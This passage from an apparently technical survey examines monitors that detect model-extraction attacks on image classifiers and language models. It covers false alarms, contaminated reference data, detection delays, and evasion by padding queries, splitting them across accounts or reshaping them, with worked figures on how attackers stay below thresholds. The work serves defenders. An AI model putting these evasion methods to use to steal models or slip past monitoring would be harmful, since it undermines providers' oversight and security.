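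In one *HODA* test, simulated honest clients sent images from a different source, STL10, covering nine of the ten classes that the CIFAR-10 model recognises. The false positive rate rose from 0.02% to 5.27%, which would mean about 5,300 false alarms on the service with 100,000 clients. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues found that raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.25 nearly eliminated the false alarms without missing more attacks. A provider could do the same only if it had such customers' images when it set the threshold.

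Averaging over several kinds of client can hide the same problem. PRADA's 0.6% false alarm rate on road signs is an average over four groups of clients, which sent German signs, Belgian signs, random pixels and the car's sequences. If all the false alarms came from one group, that group's rate was about 2.4%. The distances between queries were further from a normal distribution for clients sending German signs than for those sending Belgian signs or random pixels, even though the model was trained on German signs.

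Random draws also break up runs of related queries, such as the car's photographs of one sign. Those photographs caused many false alarms at PRADA's highest road-sign threshold. Language-model traffic has similar runs, because companies send thousands of prompts from one template and developers rerun the same test questions after every software change.

Evaluation scripts are particularly hard to distinguish from extraction. Khilar's two-scale test had flagged customers running a mathematics benchmark as often as it flagged extraction. The result held in the 17 later weeks, when the test flagged these evaluations 87–88% of the time and extraction campaigns 86% of the time. It flagged customers running MMLU, a benchmark that covers dozens of subjects, in only 2–7% of weeks. An honest customer's risk of a false alarm therefore depends on how narrow the evaluation is, and lowering the threshold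 to catch more extraction will also flag more customers who run narrow evaluations.

### When honest traffic changes

A correctly set threshold can also become wrong over time. Khilar set thresholds once, on early chat logs, and they raised false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of the intended 1%. Those later weeks contained more extreme individual users than any of the weeks used to set the thresholds, and conversation topics had moved away from the fixed reference.

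Updating the threshold helps, but not always enough. In another experiment, Khilar aimed for a 5% rate and compared three methods on groups of 100 and 500 accounts.

| How the threshold was set | False alarms, 100 accounts | False alarms, 500 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Once, on early weeks | 18.8% | 56.2% |
| From the four preceding weeks, with a fixed reference | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| From the four preceding weeks, with an updated reference | 3.4% | 28.7% |

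Updating brought the false-alarm rate down to the target for small groups, but left it at about five times the target for large ones. Larger groups have less random variation, so a real shift in honest traffic stands out more, and the test flags it as suspicious. The two-scale test avoids much of this problem because it compares two measurements of the same group of accounts, and a shift in traffic tends to change both.

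Honest accounts can also become more alike over time. Khilar measured how much accounts' queries moved together each week, on a scale where 1 is the level expected by chance. It was 1.14 in the weeks used to develop the monitor, up to April 2024, and 2.22 between May and September. The false alarm rate stayed below 2% in those later weeks, but Khilar advises providers to expect about twice their target rate.

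### Attack queries in the reference data

Every method so far assumes that past traffic is benign. A provider that starts monitoring after an extraction campaign has begun will unknowingly include some of the attacker's queries in its reference collection. Liu and colleagues measured the effect by adding attack queries to the MMD detector's reference collection and recalculating the threshold. The table shows the share of windows that set off the alarm.

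| Attack queries in the reference | Benign windows | Windows with 5% attack queries | Windows with 10% | Only attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% | 100% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% | 100% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% | 100% |

The figures look erratic, but they follow from the way MMD works. The test measures how far a window differs from the reference, so what matters is the gap between the attacker's share of each. With ρ for the attacker's share of the window and c for the share of the reference, the expected score is

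(ρ − c)² · MMD²(P_a, P_b)

where P_a and P_b are the distributions of attack and benign queries, as before. A benign window compared with a reference that is 5% attack queries has the same gap as a window with 5% attack queries compared with a clean reference. The detector flags 62.7% of the first and 59.7% of the second. When the shares are equal, the gap is zero and the alarm hardly ever goes off.

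An attacker who made up a steady 5% of traffic while the provider built its reference would be almost invisible. If the attack then stopped, most windows would set off the alarm, and the provider would find nothing wrong with them. Reaching a 5% share of a reference that includes a million benign queries takes about 53,000 attack queries, and the attacker would get useful answers to all of them.

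*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why standard conformal tests become conservative when the past scores include outliers. High scores from attackers push the threshold up, so the detector raises fewer false alarms but also misses more attacks. This is most serious when the threshold is the highest past score, since a single attacker among the supposedly benign clients can set it. The MMD detector, by contrast, raises more false alarms because it also uses the contaminated collection as its reference for normal traffic.

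### Campaigns that grow slowly

If a provider keeps updating its reference to follow honest customers, the reference can also follow an attacker. Khilar simulated a campaign that grew steadily over the eight weeks from which the monitor took its threshold. At full size, the two-scale test caught it 12% of the time, compared with 95% for the same campaign when it started suddenly. In the 17 later weeks, every detector caught the campaign much less often when it started slowly, and two almost never caught it. The table includes hollowed selection, a revised detector that groups accounts by the direction in which they deviate from normal traffic, ignoring how far.

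| Detector | Sudden campaign caught | Slow campaign caught |
|---|---|---|
| Two-scale test, threshold from eight weeks | 79% | 32% |
| Two-scale test, threshold from all earlier weeks | 80% | 2% |
| Hollowed selection | 98% | 32% |
| Multi-outlier selection | 89% | 0% |

A longer history gives little protection. The threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores, so attackers can control it once their windows make up more than 1% of the history. Eight contaminated weeks would be less than 1% only in a history of more than 800 weeks, or about 15 years. Starting slowly delays the attacker somewhat, since a campaign that grows steadily from nothing sends about half as many queries in those eight weeks as one that starts at full size.

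Keeping an old reference helps the monitor catch slow campaigns, but it causes more false alarms as normal traffic changes. With a reference frozen in the early weeks, Khilar's monitor caught 44% of slow campaigns instead of 12%, but false alarms rose to 5.2%. Khilar also tried to detect slow campaigns from the growing difference between scores against a frozen reference and scores against an updated one, but this caught only 3% of them.

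Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of the reference and past scores alongside the updated ones, and tracking how the threshold changes. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with trusted queries and controlling what is added to the collection later. That control matters most after an alarm. Pal and colleagues suggest retraining VarDetect on a client's images after a false alarm, but if the security team has wrongly cleared an attacker, VarDetect will learn to treat the attacker's queries as normal.

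## How many queries pass before an alarm

Even a monitor with a clean reference and a well-chosen threshold answers some of an attacker's queries before it raises an alarm. Three things determine how many. Most monitors need a minimum number of queries to run their test, so they have to fill a buffer. Many attacks also open with harmless-looking queries, which give the monitor nothing to detect. Once the attacker starts sending unusual queries, it takes a certain number of them to push the score past the threshold. The buffer fills during the harmless opening, so the detection delay is roughly

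delay = the larger of (buffer, opening) + queries needed as evidence

In experiments by Juuti and colleagues, PRADA caught altered digits at query 120. Nearly all of that delay came from the buffer, because PRADA can't run its first test until query 111. On road signs, most of the delay came from the 430 real images that open the attack. After the 5,000 random images that open the line-search attack, PRADA needed another 560 queries on digits but only 20 on road signs.

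A client that starts with a long run of ordinary queries can also hide the extraction queries that follow. Thousands of ordinary distances in PRADA's list can outweigh the first odd ones, but VarDetect's buffer soon drops the early queries. In one test, VarDetect raised an alarm when extraction queries made up 15% of a client's traffic, which suggests that about 15 altered images in the buffer would be enough to trigger it.

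A detector needs more queries to catch an attacker whose queries resemble benign ones. In the *HODA* retest on CIFAR-10, VarDetect caught 0.7% of the attackers who sent CIFAR-100 images when it had 100 queries from each, and 74% when it had 500.

### Published delays

The table shows the delay, or the smallest window tested or allowed, for five detectors.

| Detector | Year | Target model | Attacker's queries | Number of queries | What the number means |
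|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 2018 | Handwritten digits | Altered real images | 120–140 | Queries sent before the alarm |
| VarDetect | 2021 | Clothing, road signs, house numbers | Random pixels, altered real images, surrogate data | 100 | The fewest it can test |
| HODA, 11 saved copies | 2021 | Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | Altered real images, surrogate data | 50 | Sample size at which it caught over 99% of attackers |
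| FDINet | 2023 | Everyday objects, road signs, faces, skin lesions | Altered real images, surrogate data, generated images | 50 | Batch size at which it flagged 80–100% of batches |
| MMD window test | 2026 | Language models | Prompts from several public sources | 1,500 | Window size at which it flagged every window of pure attack traffic |

These numbers can't be used to rank the detectors, because they measure different things. PRADA's count starts at the attacker's first query, so it includes 100 real digits that gave no sign of an attack. HODA's number mostly leaves out the opening queries, because each simulated attacker's queries were selected at random from the 50,000 in an attack. In the attacks that alter real images, only 500 of those 50,000 were the unaltered originals. A real attacker would send those 500 ordinary photographs first, so HODA would probably take more than 500 queries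 to detect the attack.

Yao and colleagues took FDINet's batches from a set of 50,000 queries per attack and measured the share of batches flagged, not the time to the first alarm. The 1,500-query window in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* can hold queries from many accounts, so one attacker may have sent only a small part of it. The studies also count false alarms in different units. Any of these detectors would raise the alarm sooner if its designers accepted more false alarms.

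### What the attacker has by then

A provider cares less about the number of queries than about how good a copy the attacker can train when the alarm goes off.

To measure this for VarDetect, Pal and colleagues gave each attacker a budget of 100,000 queries, blocked the client at the first alarm, and trained a copy on the answers received up to then. The table compares the accuracy of these copies with that of copies made without a monitor.

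| Target model | Attacker's queries | No monitor, 10,000 queries | No monitor, 100,000 queries | Blocked by VarDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Surrogate photographs | 71.8% | 80.8% | 12.2% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Altered real images | 80.9% | 84.7% | 75.5% |
| Road signs | Surrogate photographs | 56.2% | 84.5% | 6.7% |
| Road signs | Altered real images | 74.0% | 90.4% | 54.1% |
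| House numbers | Surrogate photographs | 67.9% | 82.5% | 15.7% |
| House numbers | Altered real images | 57.2% | 71.1% | 41.4% |

The figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 94% and 93% for the surrogate-data copies of the road-sign and house-number models without a monitor. Those numbers match the appendix's results for adversarial examples, so they are probably a copying error. The paper also gives the blocking threshold as 0.25 in the text but 0.5 above the appendix table.

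Blocking made the copies built with surrogate data almost useless. The clothing model has ten classes, so 12.2% accuracy is barely better than guessing. *HODA* reports similar results for attackers limited to 100 surrogate photographs, whose copies of the CIFAR-10 model were 17–18% accurate, compared with 79–80% after 50,000 queries.

When blocked, the attacker who altered real images still got a copy that was 89% as accurate as the unblocked copy on clothing, and almost 60% as accurate on road signs and house numbers. On clothing, the blocked copy was more accurate than the one a surrogate-data attacker made from 10,000 answers with no monitor.

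Real examples are so valuable because they cover the inputs the copy must handle well. The altered images that follow mostly refine the decision boundary, so each one adds less. Real examples are also the hardest for a monitor to flag, since honest clients send the same kind of image. This attack therefore gets its most useful answers first, while its queries still look like ordinary use.

An attacker with more real examples can skip the altered images. Juuti and colleagues trained copies of the digit model on 50 real images per digit, or 500 queries, and reached 93% agreement with the target model. PRADA would have little to detect in those queries. Their best attack reached 97.9% agreement with 102,400 queries. For road signs, 50 real images of each of the 43 signs gave only 47% agreement.

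The same alarm can also come early enough to stop one kind of attacker but too late to stop another. To assess reconnaissance, Juuti and colleagues measured how often adversarial examples made on the copy caused the target model to give a particular wrong label. With only the 100 real digits, the examples worked 6.5% of the time, rising to 39.3% after 102,400 queries. On road signs, the rate rose from 16.9% to 84.8%. An early alarm would therefore have prevented much of this improvement, but a thief would already have had a fairly accurate digit classifier.

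Attackers who accept any wrong label need far fewer queries. With five real images per type of road sign, or 215 queries, 91% of their adversarial examples already got a wrong label. PRADA raised its earliest alarm on road signs at query 430.

How much an attacker gains from a language model's answers depends heavily on what the attacker's own model can already do. Khilar trained small models on the prompts and answers that an extraction campaign aimed at mathematics would collect, then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-0.5B gained 9.8 percentage points from 100 answers and no more from 900. It could already solve many such problems, and probably learned little more from the answers than the expected format. SmolLM2-360M started at 3.5% and kept improving with more answers.

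| Answers used for training | Gain of SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 points |
| 3,000 | 10.4 points |
| 10,000 | 15.9 points |

In Khilar's simulated campaigns, the attacker sends about 1,640 queries in the first week. If the alarm goes off then, the attacker with SmolLM2-360M has gained about 8.8 points, a little over half the gain from 10,000 answers. The attacker with Qwen2.5-0.5B had the full gain on the first day. These results come from very small models and one benchmark, and use answers from existing datasets instead of a live target model, so the exact figures may not apply to a real campaign.

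### Adding up evidence over time

A weekly test that ignores earlier weeks discards evidence. An extraction campaign may look only slightly unusual each week, but a dozen such weeks in a row are hard to explain by chance. Sequential testing, which Abraham Wald set out in 1945, combines the evidence from week to week.

Each week the provider calculates how many times more likely that week's score would be with an attack than without one, and multiplies a running product by this ratio. If traffic is benign, the product has an expected value of 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The provider can keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1% by raising the alarm only when the product reaches 100.

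During an attack, the logarithm of the product grows by an average of D a week. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the scores with an attack and the scores without one, and it measures how much information each week provides. The alarm goes off when the logarithm reaches ln(1/α), so

expected delay ≈ ln(1/α) / D

With α = 0.01 and D = 0.5 per week, the delay is 4.6 / 0.5, or about nine weeks. If the attacker halves D, the delay doubles to about 18 weeks. Reducing the false-alarm rate tenfold, to α = 0.001, with D still at 0.5 increases the delay less, to about 14 weeks.

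If weekly scores follow a bell curve, D = 0.5 means the attack raises the average score by one standard deviation. A separate test each week, with a 1% false-alarm rate, would catch such an attack in only 9% of weeks, so the first alarm would take about 11 weeks on average. Over 11 weeks without an attack, the chance of a false alarm would be about 10%. The sequential test is slightly faster and keeps the chance of a false alarm at 1% however long it runs.

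The formula assumes that the weeks are independent, that the attack continues at a steady level, and that the provider knows how scores behave both with and without an attack. In practice the provider doesn't know what the next campaign will look like, so Khilar replaces the likelihood ratio with a factor calculated from each week's conformal p-value, which needs only past benign scores.

This version's lower false-alarm rate comes with a delay. Even the most blatant campaign can't trigger the alarm before the third week. With 320 past scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/321, which multiplies the product by only 9.4. Two such weeks bring it to 89, short of the 100 needed for an alarm. In Khilar's tests, a weekly threshold typically caught the mathematics campaigns in the first week, while the cumulative rule caught them in the third. SmolLM2-360M had gained 8.8 points by the first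 week and 12.7 by the third.

### The square-root law

The same reasoning limits how much an attacker can learn while staying hidden. Suppose an attacker wants answers about mathematics and otherwise sends the same mix of queries as honest users. Let p be the share of benign queries that are about mathematics, and n the total number of queries the attacker sends. Honest users sending n queries would include about pn on mathematics. If the attacker sends m more than that, the n queries together provide the monitor with information of about

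m² / (2np(1 − p))

The attacker is likely to stay hidden as long as this is below ln(1/α), which gives

m ≈ √(2p(1 − p) · n · ln(1/α))

Under this square-root law, m grows with the square root of n, so an attacker who sends four times as many queries can hide only twice as many extra ones.

In the chat logs that Khilar used, p was 1.48%. A campaign of 1,640 queries a week sends 19,680 in twelve weeks, and about 291 of those would involve mathematics anyway. With α at 1%, the attacker can add about 51 more. The number of mathematics queries would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 17, so 51 extra is about three standard deviations above the expected count.

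The figure of 51 rests on assumptions that strongly favour the provider. The provider has to know which accounts belong to the attacker, which subject the attacker is after, and exactly how often honest users ask about it. The figure also assumes that queries are independent and that the attacker's mathematics questions are indistinguishable from those of real users. If the attacker's questions look different, detection may take fewer than 51 queries.

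If the provider doesn't know which accounts to watch, an attacker can instead pose as users who mostly ask about mathematics. Such users made up 0.25% of accounts in the logs. Khilar calculates that on a service with 100,000 accounts, about 14 extra accounts of this kind could stay hidden for twelve weeks. If each sent 33 queries a week, as accounts in the simulated campaigns did, together they could send about 5,500 queries in that time, many of them useful to the attacker.

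Actual detectors perform much worse than the ideal monitor. Khilar built a campaign from real users' prompts, half of them about mathematics. By the same theory, a monitor that knew which accounts to watch would need only three or four queries to detect this campaign. In the later test weeks, each of Khilar's three main detectors caught it at most 4% of the time.

### How to report a test

A plot of the copy's quality against the number of queries sent, with and without the monitor and at a fixed false positive rate, would be more useful to a provider than a single detection delay. The gap between the two curves would show how much the monitor reduces the copy's quality at each query budget. On clothing, with a budget of 100,000 queries, VarDetect's blocking lowered the copy's accuracy by 69 percentage points for the attacker using surrogate data, but by only nine for the attacker with real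 examples.

The simulated attacker should send queries in the order a real attack would, starting with any real examples, and the tester should repeat the experiment with different numbers of those examples. The average should include attackers the monitor misses, or it will describe only the ones it caught. The measure of the copy's quality should match the attacker's goal, since an accurate copy may not yield useful adversarial examples.

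Pal and colleagues report results for models copied with and without blocking, but they tested too few benign clients to establish a false positive rate. Khilar comes closer, reporting what the attacker has gained by the typical time of the first alarm and applying the same alarm rules to the detectors compared.

A third curve would show how well the attacker could do without the target model. An attacker with a hundred photographs of clothing could label them by hand in a few minutes and train a classifier on them. Some of the 75.5% accuracy that remained after VarDetect's blocking probably came from the photographs themselves, which no monitor could have prevented.

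## Evasion by padding: harmless queries and extra accounts

An attacker can hide unchanged extraction queries among harmless ones. The target model still answers every extraction query, so the copy is as good as it would be without the padding. But the monitor scores the mixture, which looks more like benign traffic as the attacker adds more padding.

### The price of dilution

An attacker who pads m extraction queries with harmless ones, so that the extraction queries make up a share r of the total, has to send m/r queries. That is twice as many as without padding at a share of 50%, ten times as many at 10%, and twenty times as many at 5%. Suppose an attacker needs 50,000 answers and can send 1,000 queries a day. Without padding, the attack takes 50 days. At a share of 5%, it takes 1,000 days, and the million queries could set off even a simple query counter.

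The effect of padding depends on how many of the client's queries the monitor keeps. In an MMD test on n queries, of which a share r belong to the attack, the expected score falls with r² and its random variation shrinks as 1/n, so the strength of the evidence depends on n·r². If the monitor keeps the client's whole record, n is m/r, where m is the number of attack queries, and the evidence is proportional to m·r. Halving r then doubles the attacker's bill and halves the evidence. If the monitor keeps only a fixed number of recent queries, padding doesn't increase n, and halving r cuts the evidence in each test to a quarter.

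### Dummy queries against PRADA

The Jacobian method produces a spike in PRADA's distribution of distances, so the attacker has to add dummy queries at the distances needed to fill in a bell curve around it. The target model also has to assign each dummy image to the intended class, or PRADA will compare the image with the wrong stored images.

Juuti and colleagues estimated how many dummies this would take for an attacker who knows the algorithm and the alarm threshold.

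| Target model | Attack | Extraction queries | Dummy queries | Total, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Jacobian method | 1,600 | 14,274 | 9.9 |
| Digits | Random-class variant | 1,600 | 4,764 | 4.0 |
| Digits | Line search | 10,000 | 79,980 | 9.0 |
| Road signs | Jacobian method | 6,680 | 41,160 | 7.2 |
| Road signs | Random-class variant | 6,680 | 19,986 | 4.0 |
| Road signs | Colour variant | 6,680 | 39,972 | 7.0 |
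| Road signs | Line search | 10,000 | 99,990 | 11.0 |

Evasion thus takes 300% to 1,000% more queries. The random-class variant needs the least padding, probably because of its larger steps.

These figures are lower bounds, because the researchers added suitable distances to PRADA's list without making images that would produce them. They tried to make such images but failed. The distances for random noise, and for real images with noise added, formed a second peak well away from those of the useful queries. Accepting only images whose distances were close to the average didn't help either. They also tried sending an image only if it kept the client's score above the threshold, but after about 50 images they had to search through thousands of candidates to find another.

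The failures rule out a few simple ways of padding, but a more determined attacker might find a better one. An attacker also needs the extra queries only if PRADA would otherwise detect the attack. Attackers who send surrogate photographs often pass its test without padding.

### Padding VarDetect's buffer

VarDetect compares a client's last 100 queries with the training data. Because it looks at a fixed number of queries, however far apart they are, an attacker gains nothing by waiting between extraction queries and has to send harmless ones in between. Pal and colleagues tested attackers who mixed in ordinary images of the kind the target model was built for. They point out that the same mixture could come from an account shared by several people, only one of whom is copying the model.

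At a threshold of 0.25, VarDetect caught the attackers on Fashion-MNIST when extraction queries made up 15% of their traffic, but not at 5%. It also caught attackers at 15% on the other two datasets, except for the one who sent surrogate photographs to the road-sign model, who was caught at 25%. These results come from the paper's appendix, which gives the threshold as 0.5, although the main text gives 0.25 for the same experiment.

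This pattern is roughly to be expected, because VarDetect uses the MMD itself, not its square, so the score should fall in proportion to the attacker's share. On Fashion-MNIST, undiluted attack traffic scored between 1.5 and 2.5. A 15% share would reduce that to about 0.23 to 0.38, around or above the threshold of 0.25, and a 5% share would reduce it to about 0.08 to 0.13, well below the threshold. Random sampling adds a little to each score. On road signs, the surrogate photographs scored only 0.5 to 1 undiluted, so they needed less padding.

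Pal and colleagues conclude that VarDetect forces an attacker to send 4 to 6.67 times as many queries. Those numbers are 1/0.25 and 1/0.15, where 0.25 and 0.15 are the shares of attack queries in the stream at which VarDetect still catches the attacker. On Fashion-MNIST, an attacker who sends 6.67 times as many queries is caught and one who sends 20 times as many escapes, so the multiple needed for evasion lies somewhere between the two. The published range happens to be right for surrogate photographs on road signs, because that attacker is caught at 4 times as many queries and escapes at 6.67.

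### Longer records in HODA

HODA compares the hardness of a client's queries with that of ordinary images. *HODA* considers an attacker who pads the attack with 1,000 ordinary images from the target model's field, repeating them when they run out. The more padding the attacker used, the more queries HODA needed to detect the attack. With records of up to 4,000 queries, it still caught most attackers, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. It performed poorly against surrogate-data attacks on the CIFAR-10 model when 90% of the queries were ordinary images, but that much padding means the attacker must send ten times as many queries. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues expect records longer than 4,000 queries to help, but they didn't have enough images to test this.

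The earlier example of hardness histograms shows why HODA needs such long records. Surrogate photographs alone had a distance of 0.56 from the normal histogram. The distance falls to 0.018 if half of the queries are ordinary images, and to about 0.0003 if 90% are. An honest client's distance is about 0.01 after 100 queries by chance, and shrinks in proportion to the length of the record. It takes around 3,000 queries to reach 0.0003, so HODA needs at least that many before an attacker sending 90% ordinary images begins to stand out.

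Sadeghzadeh and colleagues argue, but did not test, that attackers without ordinary images would find HODA harder to evade. These attackers would need easy images to make the histogram look normal, but they can't tell which of their images are easy because they can't run the provider's saved copies of the model.

### FDINet's dummy-query test

Yao and colleagues gave their attackers 50,000 extraction queries and added benign images to each batch of 50, raising the share of padding in steps of ten percentage points until FDINet accepted the batch. The attackers had to send between 75,025 and 240,634 extra images, depending on the attack and the target model, which brought the total to 2.5 to 5.8 times the original number of queries. The paper reports these totals as increases, so its "+581%" actually means 481% more queries.

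Yao and colleagues estimate that evasion takes about 3.5 times as many queries as the original attack. They call this a lower bound, but their other results suggest that evasion could take fewer queries on road signs. FDINet flags about 96% of attack queries and 44% of honest ones for the road-sign model, and it raises an alarm when a batch of 50 has at least 39 flags. If half of the batch is padding, the expected number of flags is 25 × 0.96 + 25 × 0.44, or 35. Most such batches should therefore pass, with only twice as many queries as the original attack.

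Attackers need fairly little padding here because the alarm threshold is set high enough for honest clients to collect many flags without triggering it, and attackers can collect just as many.

### Where the padding comes from

In all these tests of VarDetect, HODA and FDINet, the attacker already has images that the monitor accepts as ordinary. A real attacker may find them difficult to collect. Evading FDINet on skin lesions would take at least 75,000 harmless images, and an attacker with that many real pictures of skin lesions could use them as the extraction queries instead.

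An attacker who pads with new ordinary images can also train the copy on the target model's labels for them. In the digit experiment by Dziedzic and colleagues, such labels were enough to train an accurate copy. When the padding is this useful, the formula 1/r overstates how many queries the attacker needs.

An attacker with few ordinary images has to repeat them, and the repeats don't improve the copied model. In the HODA test with 90% padding, a record of 4,000 queries contained 3,600 ordinary ones drawn from 1,000 images, so each image appeared 3.6 times on average. HODA stores only a histogram, so it cannot detect the repeats, but a separate check for duplicates could.

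### Padding prompts to a language model

Attackers can find ordinary prompts more easily than medical images, because researchers have published large collections of real conversations. The mixed windows in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* can therefore represent either many customers' queries or a single account that pads its extraction queries with ordinary prompts.

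When extraction prompts make up 5% of queries, the MMD detector's average detection rate of 59% is a problem for an attacker who needs many answers. Sending 1,500 extraction prompts at that share takes 30,000 queries, which fill 20 windows. If the detector catches each window independently at that rate, the attacker has practically no chance of getting through all 20 undetected. But at the 4% detection rate for the hardest combination of attack and benign prompts, the chance is about 44%.

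The test also assumes that the attacker's padding has the same mix of subjects as the benign traffic the provider uses for comparison. A real attacker can't see other customers' prompts, and padding with a different mix may raise the score instead of lowering it.

Khilar tested padding on campaigns spread over 50 accounts. Half of each account's queries were real users' prompts from the chat logs, and the other half were the usual mathematics problems. This padding reduced the share of weeks in which the two-scale test detected the campaign from 85% to between 21% and 24%. Adding a real user's follow-up message after every mathematics problem had about the same effect.

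Padding works here because the two-scale test selects accounts partly by how far they deviate from normal traffic. An account that divides its queries between mathematics and ordinary subjects deviates less, so it stands out less than honest users with a single strong interest. But the 50 accounts still deviate in the same direction, towards mathematics.

Hollowed selection uses this shared direction. It removes each account's comparison with itself from the table of similarities, subtracts the drift common to all accounts, and scales every account's deviation to the same length. Suppose two attacking accounts have deviations (6, 1) and (6, −1), where the first number represents their shared interest in mathematics. Without scaling, their similarity is the dot product, 36 − 1 = 35. If padding halves the first number, it drops to 9 − 1 = 8. With both deviations scaled to length 1, the similarity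 drops only from 0.95 to 0.80.

The table shows how often each detector caught the campaigns, first in the weeks Khilar used to develop the detectors and then in the 17 later weeks.

| Detector | No padding, development | Half padding, development | No padding, later weeks | Half padding, later weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-scale test | 79–93% | 21–24% | 86% | 0% |
| Hollowed selection | 100% | 44–48% | 100% | 50–57% |
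| Multi-outlier selection | 100% | 36–42% | 97% | 0% |

Hollowed selection restored detection of about half of the padded campaigns, with false alarms in about 2% of the later windows. It detected 89% of them with a different sentence encoder, and 96% when it examined whole weekly populations. Multi-outlier selection failed in the later weeks because the padded campaign no longer exceeded its threshold, which has to be high enough to allow for the most unusual honest group among all the groups scored.

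The attacking accounts made up at least 14% of each population in these tests. Khilar then put the same 50 padded accounts into larger populations and chose the threshold afterwards. Hollowed selection caught every campaign in a population of 250 accounts, 10% of campaigns in a population of 1,000, and none in a population of 2,500. It therefore works for a small group of accounts that the provider already has reason to examine together, but not yet for a large service.

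### When padding costs little

Padding doesn't always reduce the copy's quality in proportion. Khilar kept the total number of queries the same in padded and unpadded campaigns, so an attacker who used half of them as padding got half as many mathematics answers. But the small model SmolLM2-360M lost less than half of its gain on school mathematics problems.

| Total queries | Gain without padding | Gain with half padding |
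|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 points | 3.9 points |
| 3,000 | 10.4 points | 7.6 points |
| 10,000 | 15.9 points | 12.1 points |

The loss shrinks from 48% to 24% as the campaign grows, because later answers add less than early ones. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which could already solve many of the problems, lost nothing to padding. Whether padding is worth the loss depends on the monitor. Against the two-scale test, padding in the later weeks usually kept the campaign hidden for at least three months. Hollowed selection typically caught the campaign in the first week with or without padding, and by then padding had reduced the attacker's gain from 8.8 points to 5.6.

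The cost of padding depends on how the provider charges. If every query costs the same and only 5% of them are extraction queries, padding multiplies the bill by 20. This could deter someone who needs millions of queries, but Orekondy and colleagues spent only $30 on their copy, which padding would have raised to $600. Language-model providers usually charge by the length of the text, so short harmless prompts cost less than long extraction prompts. With a flat monthly fee, padding is free until the account reaches its usage limit, and after that it slows the attacker down.

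An attacker may also have real uses for the service. A software company that already sends a model 95,000 ordinary requests a month can add 5,000 extraction queries and keep them to 5% of its traffic without buying any padding. The provider has little reason to object to the ordinary requests, since they are a paying customer's normal work.

Resellers have even better cover in their customers' queries. In the 5,380-account campaign that Anthropic reported, a reseller forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days. The customers wrote the prompts, and the operator could save the answers as training data. The same queries served as both cover and extraction, so no padding ratio applies. If a reseller's traffic has the same statistical pattern as that of its users, a monitor that sees only the queries can't distinguish the two. A reseller might still be detectable if it mixes several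 people's conversations in one account or forwards only the most valuable requests. Khilar did not simulate this and considers it the most important open experiment.

### Splitting the queries over accounts

An attacker can also divide extraction queries among many accounts instead of hiding them among harmless ones. A monitor that needs 100 queries for its test never examines an account that sends 99, so about 500 accounts could send 50,000 extraction queries with no padding. The attacker needs more accounts rather than more queries, as with SEAT's account multiplier, and each account may require a phone number or a payment card. The attacker needs fewer accounts when the monitor waits for more queries before testing. If HODA waits for 4,000 queries so that it can detect extraction despite padding, 13 accounts are enough to send the same 50,000 queries without being tested. Juuti and colleagues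 acknowledged that enough clients working together could evade PRADA.

A provider can respond to an attack spread over many accounts by pooling the queries of all its accounts. But honest customers' queries then dilute the attacker's without any padding, and an attacker who adds accounts slowly can also distort the monitor's baseline for normal traffic. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) found that PRADA detected nothing once the attacker had spread the queries over many accounts. Pooling all accounts restored detection only until the attacker mixed in harmless traffic, after which nearly every alarm was false.

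## Evasion by reshaping the extraction queries

Padding and extra accounts leave the extraction queries unchanged, but an attacker can also choose or alter those queries so that the monitor scores them as benign. This needn't increase the number of queries, but it may make each one less useful. A substitute model learns most from answers it could not have predicted, and many attacks get such answers by sending unusual inputs, such as images altered to move them towards the decision boundary. If the attacker replaces these with more ordinary queries, the substitute may learn less and end up a worse copy.

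To measure how much an attacker loses by reshaping queries, a study has to report both how often the monitor catches those queries and how good a copy of the model they produce. Most published tests report only the detection rate.

### Larger steps against PRADA

The Jacobian method changes each of the 3,072 values in a road-sign image by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, which moves the image about 5.5 units. The random-class variant by Juuti and colleagues can change each value by up to 0.25, which moves the image up to 13.9 units. That is far enough to evade PRADA at its two lower road-sign thresholds.

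Juuti and colleagues concluded that an attacker could evade PRADA by choosing the step size carefully, but warned that this might make the copied model worse. Their experiments suggest that the effect depends on the attacker's goal. On road signs, larger steps made adversarial examples built on the copy more likely to fool the target model, which helps an attacker doing reconnaissance, but lowered the copy's agreement with the target, which hurts one trying to steal the model. On digits, larger steps improved both measures, though PRADA still detected the attack early.

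They did not tune the step size to avoid triggering the alarm and train a copy at each setting, so it is unknown how much deliberate evasion would degrade the copy.

### The gradient attack on VarDetect's encoder

VarDetect's designers did test an attacker who set out to fool it. Pal and colleagues gave this attacker the encoder itself and the centre μ_C around which it places the training images. The attacker changes the pixels of each attack image x in many small steps, using the encoder's gradients to reduce

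‖μ(x) − μ_C‖

where μ(x) is the image's embedding. They tried this on handwritten digits with all three kinds of attack query, using step sizes from 0.0001 to 1 and up to 5,000 steps. It never succeeded.

The attacker had far more access than a real one would, but its objective was poor because it pulled every image towards the same point, while VarDetect compares whole distributions. Even if the attack had put every embedding exactly at μ_C, it would almost certainly have set off the alarm. If the training embeddings have a spread of 1 in each of the 32 dimensions, the MMD with VarDetect's five kernels would be about 1.1, more than four times the alarm threshold of 0.25. With a third of that spread, it would still be about 0.8.

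The attack may also have failed because it moved the embedding away from μ_C. The paper prints the update rule with a plus sign, which would have this effect, but the sign could be a misprint.

The attacker could in principle have turned each image into an ordinary handwritten digit, which VarDetect accepts. The paper mentions no limit on how much an image may change, and 5,000 steps of 0.001 can take a pixel from black to white. The search missed these images even though it could have reached them, so its failure is weak evidence that VarDetect is hard to fool.

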